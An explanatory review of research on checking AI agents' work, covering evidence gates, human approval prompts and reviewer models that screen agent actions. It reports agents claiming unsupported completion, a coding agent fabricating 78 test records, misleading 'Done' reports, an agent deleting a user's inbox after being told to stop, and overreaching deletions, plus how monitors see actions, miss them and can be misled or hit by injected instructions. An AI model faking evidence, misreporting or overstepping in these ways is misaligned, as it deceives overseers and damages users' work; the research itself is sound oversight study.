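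Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, measured the gap between apparent and supported completion for agents that browse websites. They wrote 220 tasks in English and Korean and listed the information an agent must see on the site to justify an answer to each. For task $t$, let $s(t)=1$ if the answer appears to complete the task, $e(t)=1$ if the agent saw the required information, and $g(t)=1$ if that information supports the answer's main claims. Each value is otherwise 0. The apparent and supported completion rates over the set of tasks $T$ are

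$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} s(t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} s(t)\,e(t)\,g(t).$$

These are the results for the three commercial agents, combining both languages:

| Agent | Appeared to complete the task | Also saw the required information | Also gave a supported answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 83.2% | 70.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude | 75.9% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| GPT | 60.9% | 49.5% | 35.0% |

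In one example, a user asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises it as a real medical condition, but it had only reached a page of search results about topics such as "Diabetes Burnout", and that claim appeared nowhere on its screen.

Nam and colleagues count a correct answer from memory as unsupported, so the gap does not measure how often answers are false. This rule makes more sense for prices and opening hours, which change, than for stable facts. A model did the scoring, and it agreed with human judges on about 91% of a sample of 126 runs.

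### A gate for conclusions

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, describe a system that refuses to report a conclusion until recorded checks justify it. Suppose a company investigates a report of a software vulnerability only if the report has a description and either (a) a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or (b) a link to a published advisory. PRIME handles the review like this:

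1. Before any checks, it fixes these combinations, called *evidence routes*. A failed check therefore can't lead anyone to rewrite the requirements.
2. The agent checks for a curator's review and finds none. Separate software records the result in a ledger, which closes route (a).
3. If the agent tries to report that the vulnerability is ready for investigation, the gate refuses.
4. PRIME points out that route (b) is still open and lists the checks it needs. Khosravi and Huo call this *guidance*.
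5. If the agent stops anyway, the software can run those checks itself, which they call *completion*.

They tested PRIME on SUFFICE, a benchmark they built from public records on software security, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task has three possible conclusions of increasing strength. An agent scores 33.3, 66.7 or 100 for the strongest conclusion it reports that the records support. The best possible average was 59.2, because many records don't support the strongest conclusion. These are the results on 480 tasks with Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model:

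| Version | Tasks with an unsupported conclusion | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate, but the agent sees the requirements and its own ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Gate alone | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate and guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate, guidance and completion | 0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent the requirements didn't make it follow them. It reported 67 conclusions even though its own ledger showed a failed check on every route to them. The gate stopped these false authorisations, but with the gate alone the agent earned only about half of the available score, because it tended to settle for a weaker conclusion when a further check would have justified a stronger one. Guidance recovered about half of the missing score, and completion recovered the rest. Some of the ungated agent's 38 points came from luck, since the scoring gives credit for true conclusions that the agent never checked.

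Khosravi and Huo built failures into 199 of the 480 tasks by setting requirements that the records did not meet, including some that no record could meet, so the 26.7% does not estimate how often agents make such errors at work. The zeros follow from the design because the gate and the scoring used the same requirements. The main finding, from the scores, is that a gate needs some way to finish the checks. When the software already specifies which field holds each fact, an ordinary script can finish the checks without an agent. Agents are more useful when someone has to find the evidence first.

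### What a gate costs in coverage

Most gates can't finish every check, so they withhold some answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the two standard measures for systems that do this: *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. As with miss rates and false-block rates, neither measure is enough on its own.

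These numbers are invented to show the calculation. An agent produces 1,000 answers, of which 90% are correct and the other 100 are wrong. A gate releases 700 answers, of which 97% are correct, and sends the other 300 to people.

| | Released | Sent to people | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 679 | 221 | 900 |
| Wrong | 21 | 79 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The gate lowers coverage from 100% to 70% and risk from 10% to 3%. It misses 21% of the errors and holds back 221 of the 900 correct answers, a false-block rate of about 25%. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls such answers "lost value". People have to read almost four held-back answers for each error they could find. Reading all 300 takes 25 hours at five minutes per answer.

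The whole system will also make more than these 21 errors unless reviewers correct every mistake in the other 300 answers. If they correct 90% of the 79 errors they receive, about 8 remain and the total is 29. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when a company's agent is ready to deploy, counts human review as part of the system.

A good system can do better than this example by improving its answers as well as withholding some. *MuninAI* (2026) compares models working alone with the same models inside a system for research groups. Putting the small model gpt-oss-20b in the system reduced coverage from 84.4% to 62.8% and risk from 51.8% to 10.4%. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 437 to 65, and correct answers rose from about 407 to 563.

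### How evidence fails

The easiest way for an agent to pass an evidence gate is to make up the evidence. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that checks every change coding agents propose to a software project. During development, an agent filed evidence for features it had never tested, giving the status as "passed" and the witness as "governance-audit". The paper reports 78 incidents of fabricated evidence. The gate required a record of a test but let the agent write that record, so inventing one was quicker than running the test.

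Gorinevski made three changes. The system now accepts evidence only from registered sources, such as its own test software. The server, not the agent, computes a digital fingerprint of the test files. A single operation runs the tests and files the result, so an agent can't file a result without running the tests. These defences depend on the test software reporting results accurately, and Gorinevski doesn't report how often agents tried to get around them afterwards.

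Records should come from the system because an agent's text can't independently confirm the agent's own work. If the agent is wrong about having run a test, its report will be wrong too. A record that the software creates while running the test doesn't depend on the agent's account.

A genuine record can still fail to support the conclusion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The agent did all of this, but it uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the change the user wanted was still missing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for research agents, between *fabricated* numbers, which never came from any experiment, and *misattributed* numbers, which are real but belong to a different experiment, measure or run. A gate that only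 checks whether a number appears somewhere in the logs would catch the fabricated number but accept the misattributed one.

The remedy is to specify which observation would establish the result. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) do this for agents that configure computer networks. A router may accept a command without the change taking effect elsewhere in the network, so their system, EvidenceNet, lists the observations it needs after a change and the router each must come from. Trusted software called a broker collects them and records each observation's source, command, output and time. The agents can't create or alter these records, and any later configuration change made through the system makes them out of date.

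Zhang, Huang and Qiu replayed 45 sets of commands, of which 32 produced the intended network. A method given only the record of the commands accepted none of the 45, while EvidenceNet accepted exactly the 32 successes. They also prepared 27 sets of observations that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or were out of date. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, but EvidenceNet rejected them all. The 27 came from only three original runs, so they show that the checks work as designed, not how often such problems occur. The broker also can't verify that a compromised router is reporting its true state.

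Many designs use another model to judge the evidence, which brings back some of the uncertainty the evidence requirement was meant to remove. Zhang, Huang and Qiu altered sets of observations in ways that EvidenceNet's fixed rules didn't cover, such as presenting a monitoring summary as a router's direct output. Two model verifiers accepted all 24 altered sets. A simple program written to detect those defects rejected all 24, though it would miss any other kind of defect.

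Khosravi and Huo found a similar weakness when a model judged written evidence in 240 of their tasks. About 10% of the judgements that PRIME accepted were wrong, and it reported unsupported conclusions in 4.6% of tasks, no better than the 4.2% for an agent with no gate. Requiring a second, agreeing judgement reduced the rate of unsupported conclusions to 0.8%. The average score fell only from 57.5 to 55.1, and each task needed an average of 1.2 more model calls. A second judgement may be worth the extra calls and slightly lower score when no exact check exists, but software should handle any check it can do exactly.

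Evidence routes can also be incomplete, as the machine-translated airline and retail policies were. Khosravi and Huo had a model turn a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results into evidence routes, then applied them to real trial registrations. The model left out a rule that extends some deadlines. A script using these routes reached 70 unsupported conclusions on 1,999 registrations, 55 of them for trials involving that rule. On 600 of the registrations, an agent with no gate reported no unsupported conclusions, while PRIME with completion reported them for 3.2%. The agent with no gate had usually stopped at a weaker conclusion, so the missing rule rarely mattered. Completion went on to the strongest conclusion that the faulty requirements allowed.

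## Asking people to approve the agent's actions

Many of the designs described so far, including VeriWeave and Meta's rule, leave some decisions to a person. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that this person would always decide correctly. Experiments with users suggest that this assumption is far too generous, at least for the most familiar arrangement, the *approval prompt*, in which the agent stops before an action and asks the person to allow that one action.

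A designer can also bring the person in at other points. This table shows the options for the HR assistant.

| The person's job | With the HR assistant | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve each action | A manager sees "pay E102 $500" and clicks "allow" or "deny" | Noticing one bad prompt among many good ones |
| Approve a plan | The manager reads "find Sarah Smith, pay her $500, check the ledger" before work starts | The plan mentions the risky step, and the agent keeps to the plan |
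| Watch and interrupt | The manager follows the agent's log and can press stop | Someone is looking, and the stop takes effect before the payment |
| Review the result | The manager checks the finished payment | The error shows in the result, and someone can still undo it |

People often combine several ways of overseeing an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers planned with their agents, reviewed the results, and tried to prevent mistakes before an agent started, for example by listing things it must never delete.

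### Are people indispensable?

Wang and colleagues argue that people are more reliable than automation. They examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that boundaries set by users, approval prompts and user-written policies each appeared in at least 14. They found none that relied on a model to check each action against what the user wanted. They treat this as a natural experiment in which companies working separately all reached the same conclusion about people and automation.

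That argument is weaker now. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code. Among other things, the check compares actions with the user's intent. The product counts were also never strong evidence that approval works, since a company might add approval prompts because they are easy to build.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a user's request often leaves out facts that only the user knows, such as which Sarah should get a bonus, and that a more capable model can't recover them from the request. They add that a model guarding another model may follow the same injected instructions. They accept that current approval systems work badly and turn users into "OK-button machines", but they want to improve people's role instead of removing it.

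Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that agents need oversight, but argue that using agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. When most approvals are routine, people fall back on quick, habitual judgements. Because the agent does the work, they also practise less and lose track of what is going on. They are then least prepared for the rare case when they need to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, and careless approvals reward plans that are easy to skim.

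One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. The difference is real, but much of their evidence that skills fade comes from studies of older kinds of automation and of chatbots, and from developers' own accounts. It is still uncertain whether people get worse at overseeing agents, and how quickly.

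The two positions are compatible because they concern different abilities. A manager may be the only person who knows which Sarah earned the bonus, and may still overlook a dangerous command after approving 50 harmless ones. An approval prompt relies on the person both to confirm what they want and to spot what is dangerous.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of the second ability. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

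Just 143 testers (13.6%) caught the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. (The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.)

The fall from 17% to 5% fits what Anthropic and others call *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that follows many routine approval prompts. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but a designer shouldn't expect it to make them reliable at catching dangerous commands.

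Ray's formula from the first section can be used to estimate the effect of such a miss rate on a whole task. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and a task takes 50 tool calls. With no check, the chance that at least one harmful action runs is about 39%. With a person who misses 86.4% of the harmful actions, it is about 35%.

The 13.6% may not apply directly to other workplaces. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers reached 50 prompts. If those who clicked through quickly got further, part of the decline reflects which testers remained rather than fatigue.

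The company also had a product to justify, because it published the result when it announced that its own automatic check was replacing manual approval. Willison, a programmer who discussed the announcement on his weblog, finds it entirely believable that asking people for constant confirmation doesn't keep them safe, but this is an opinion, not a replication. Still, the detection rate would have to be nearly four times higher for testers to have caught half of the commands.

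People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and making purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. The published counts imply that the first group blocked roughly 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 54% for the model and 40% for the group with rules.

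Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, 7 of which deserved a refusal. They had also practised judging examples, and the actions came from everyday life. The comparison can't show which difference mattered most, but it suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. However, a real agent that overreached that often would hardly be worth using.

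Some approval prompts don't tell users enough to judge the action, however carefully they read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. A more useful prompt would list the files the command will change or delete, although these can be difficult to work out in advance.

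In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The figure is weak evidence on its own, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of proposed actions if 99% were fine. It is worrying mainly because the testers approved nearly as readily when the command was dangerous.

### How users loosen the controls

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic puts the share who allowed any command at 5%, and the share with rules such as "allow anything run by Python" at another 43%. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere the user can. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks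 or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the paper's 290 reports of damage. The reports don't record how often people used it without trouble, so we can't use them to estimate how much it raises the risk.

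Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes can be much less careful about the actions it takes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because a command that reads a password file may leave no trace in the finished program.

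Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may simply hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. But the result gives little support to the idea that telling people about the dangers will make them read each prompt. The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so the percentages are rough. (The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast.)

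Standing rules could spare users from repeated decisions, but people may be reluctant to commit to them. In Yan's experiment, the third group had to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. Users had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. Yan concludes that expressing a preference is different from committing to a boundary. A designer who offers "ask" as a cautious middle option should therefore expect users to be prompted for most decisions.

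### Approving the plan

Users engage more with plans than with requests to approve single actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single-action requests. Plans are presented less often, cover more of the work and describe it in terms closer to the user's own goal.

The rejection rate shows that people use plans to steer the agent, which is valuable in itself, but it doesn't show that they catch dangers in plans. A developer may reject a safe plan because another design would be easier to maintain. Anthropic reports no test with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, so the 39% and the 13.6% measure different things.

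One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it made an important technical decision in one part and a conflicting one hours later. Developers therefore planned first, agreeing on the structure and dividing the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They found it hard to judge how much detail the agent needed, and one complained of having to explain things that would be obvious to a colleague.

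Some of them then relied on the plan too heavily, treating it as a faithful account of what the agent had done and judging the finished work partly by how sensible the plan looked. But an agent can depart from its plan or carry out a sensible step badly. The plan-then-execute pattern described earlier would remove part of this problem, because the harness runs only the tool calls in the approved list. When a plan is written only in prose, the person approving it has to rely on the agent to follow it.

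### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users rely less on approving each action and more on interrupting the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of the agent's turns.

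Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, so a user who turns off prompts may still be supervising. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Interruptions are also a poor measure of danger avoided. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

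Dhanorkar and colleagues found that most of the developers they interviewed never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again, because correcting it partway through didn't get it back on track. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the participants mostly gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly. Longer jobs give people more reason to monitor an agent but make it harder to keep watching. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

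An interruption also has to actually stop the agent. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and carried on after being told to stop. Both instructions were only text for the model to interpret. A stop button should act on the harness, so that no further tool call runs whatever the model does next. It still can't restore messages the agent has already deleted.

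### Reviewing the finished work

Reviewing the result interrupts people least, but errors can be hard to see by then. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its steps and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

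The first study looked at how people worked with the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

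The second study tested three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the main steps, a written account linked each statement to a screenshot, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written account with screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
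| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because it shows that the agent took a sensible step but not whether the agent did it properly. However, each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record and compared this new interface with the original. The new interface reduced the average time people took to identify a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. But the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 with the original interface to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale. One possible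 reason for the higher confidence is that the new interface showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied similar failures in programming. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a *silent* defect that the supplied tests did not catch, and in two it had a *visible* defect that made the tests fail. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

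Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Visible defects have no comparable detection rate, because failed tests revealed them and participants couldn't hand in their work until the tests passed. The table shows where participants went wrong with the silent defects.

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
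| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed two more defects without a targeted check.)

Most participants checked the agent's work, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

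Participants rarely knew when they had failed to fix a silent defect. Of the 43 they left unfixed, they handed in 34 (79%) with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. A designer therefore can't rely on reviewers to ask for help when they need it. Programming skill mattered more than confidence. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. These results give some support to Mitchell and colleagues, because if using agents does erode programming skill, it makes people worse at reviewing.

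Reviewers can also improve. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Part of the improvement may have come from practice. A visible failure may also have made people more alert, perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

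The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, but it doesn't catch the defects that participants missed in this experiment. Some recognised that the method was only as good as the tests, and one argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests instead of reading the code.

### Being asked and being in control

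A person can approve every action an agent takes and still have little control over it, because an approval prompt guarantees only that the agent waits for a click. To be in control, the person also needs to understand what an action will do, have the time and skill to judge it, and be able to stop or reverse it.

The evidence is strongest against using approval of each action as the main defence against rare, dangerous commands. Reviewing finished work catches some errors, particularly when a skilled reviewer tests the points most likely to fail, but people in these experiments missed about half or more of the hidden errors. There is good evidence that people engage with an agent's plans and interrupt its work, but almost no evidence on how much harm this prevents.

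People are more useful when the agent asks for something only they know, such as which John to update in Sohail and Haider's experiment. They don't have to notice anything suspicious to answer. Wang and colleagues cite work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which agents that could ask for clarification did up to 74% better on vague tasks than agents that couldn't. The Decoder reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

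Some decisions will still need a person to look for errors, and an organisation can measure how well its reviewers do this. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known mistakes, or *canaries*, among the agent's proposals. The dangerous command in Anthropic's study was in effect a canary, and a payroll department could plant harmless fake payments to measure how often its reviewers miss them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, take turns at the work, and have no output targets that reward quick approval. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may dislike systems that slow them down. They do not test whether these measures together would improve the oversight of agents.

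Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. For example, the HR assistant might ask the manager at the start which Sarah should get the bonus and how much, then show both details and hold the payment for a day. The manager would answer one question instead of approving every lookup, and could still cancel a mistaken payment before any money moved.

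## Letting software review actions and call a person when needed

Designers who can't rely on people to catch dangerous actions can leave most approvals to a *reviewer model*, a separate model that decides whether the agent's proposed action may run. Only a few cases then go to a person, a step called *escalation*. Two major coding agents work this way. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex in April. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode by default.

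### How auto mode handles a command

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents overreached. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. Auto mode would handle that command like this:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as "allow anything run by Python".
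2. The harness lets some actions skip review. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit most files in the project folder because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Deleting branches on a server doesn't qualify, so the command goes to the reviewer model.
3. The harness gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations and the tools' results.
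4. In the first stage, the reviewer answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. Most actions pass here.
5. If the first stage flags the command, the same model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. It should block this deletion, because the request was vague and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
6. The harness tells the agent that it has blocked the command and that it should find a safer approach, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

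Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer. For example, an agent trying to delete the branches might write that the user had already agreed. Anthropic also withholds tool results, which can contain injected instructions, and this keeps most hostile text away from the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on a set of overreaching actions when it was given the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest of these actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

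The disadvantage is that the reviewer lacks facts it may need. If an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or invented it. Anthropic has since changed the harness to collect some facts. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, the harness checks whether there are any and passes the result to the reviewer.

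A user can set further limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push" to stop the agent from uploading code. The reviewer rereads the conversation at each check and blocks actions the user has ruled out. But the harness shortens long conversations, which can remove the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a formal rule for anything that must never happen.

### When a person gets involved

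Auto mode prompts the user after repeated blocks, when a rule requires it, and for certain tools that always need consent. False blocks alone would rarely trigger the limit of 20 blocks, because at a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 legitimate actions to reach it. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. They could also mean an agent keeps pursuing something it shouldn't.

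This kind of escalation doesn't help when the reviewer wrongly allows an action, because the action runs without anyone being prompted. A designer who wants a person to see a particular kind of action has to set that rule in advance, so that it applies whatever the reviewer decides.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This reduces interruptions, but it also removes some of the exchanges where people help most, such as saying which Sarah should get the bonus. In most sessions, an agent whose action is blocked now sees only the words "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written explanation. That may make it harder to recover, since Sohail and Haider's agent did better when error messages explained the problem.

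### How Codex's review differs

Codex relies more on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent works freely inside the sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What skips review | Reading, most edits in the project folder, and actions the user's narrow rules allow | Anything the sandbox and existing rules allow |
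| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a few facts from the harness | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results |
| What happens after repeated blocks | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets a prompt | After 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn |

The Codex reviewer can see whether a job's name came from a real list and can run its own read-only checks, but it is also more exposed to misleading text. The companies' published tests differ in too many other ways to show which choice is better.

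*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found another approach in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have required 720 prompts. The reviewer removed nearly all of these interruptions, though the sandbox had already prevented thousands more.

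The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but the figure is weak evidence that its approvals are correct, because users approve almost everything. On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or steal data, but only 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those extra misses too minor to matter. They also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and warn that it can't be relied on to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

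### Error rates on real work

The error rates in the first section's example come from Anthropic's March tests of these two stages. On 10,000 tool calls by agents its employees used, the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% on real overreaching actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The test included only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic had so few because it needed cases in which an agent had actually attempted something dangerous.

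In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a *pull request*, or set of code changes submitted for review), and the agent then overwrites the project's shared history. The reviewer detects the overwriting but treats the general request as permission for it. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

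In August, Anthropic published more favourable results, including the experiment in which auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands and human testers caught 13.6%. These commands were clearly dangerous, so the reviewer didn't have to judge how much a vague request allowed. Its 11% miss rate is therefore not an update to the earlier 17% figure.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

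That comparison is harder to interpret than the experiment with planted commands. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work. Flagging could also distort the percentages if the safety systems flag attempts that auto mode then blocks, because those sessions add to the total without adding any harm. The sample covers only accounts that agreed to share data, and the percentages don't apply to unflagged sessions.

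The evidence on productivity has similar problems. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests. But people who write a lot of code may be more likely to choose auto mode, and submitting more pull requests doesn't show that the code was good. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, which is another reason for caution about these figures.

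Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a company article about selected customers, reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of recent session transcripts included a block, which Vorwerck treats as evidence that the check is useful. But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 legitimate actions would have about a 10% chance of a block even if the agent never overreached. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to know whether the blocks helped.

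### Requests that leave the limits unclear

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the target or scope is not. The requests cover four tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files (Machine Heart, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*). Each task has 32 versions, differing in how specific the request is, how many things the action could affect and how sensitive the environment is.

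The agents made 253 changes. The published counts and rates imply this breakdown:

| | Should have been blocked | Missed | Should have been allowed | Wrongly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions the reviewer saw | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

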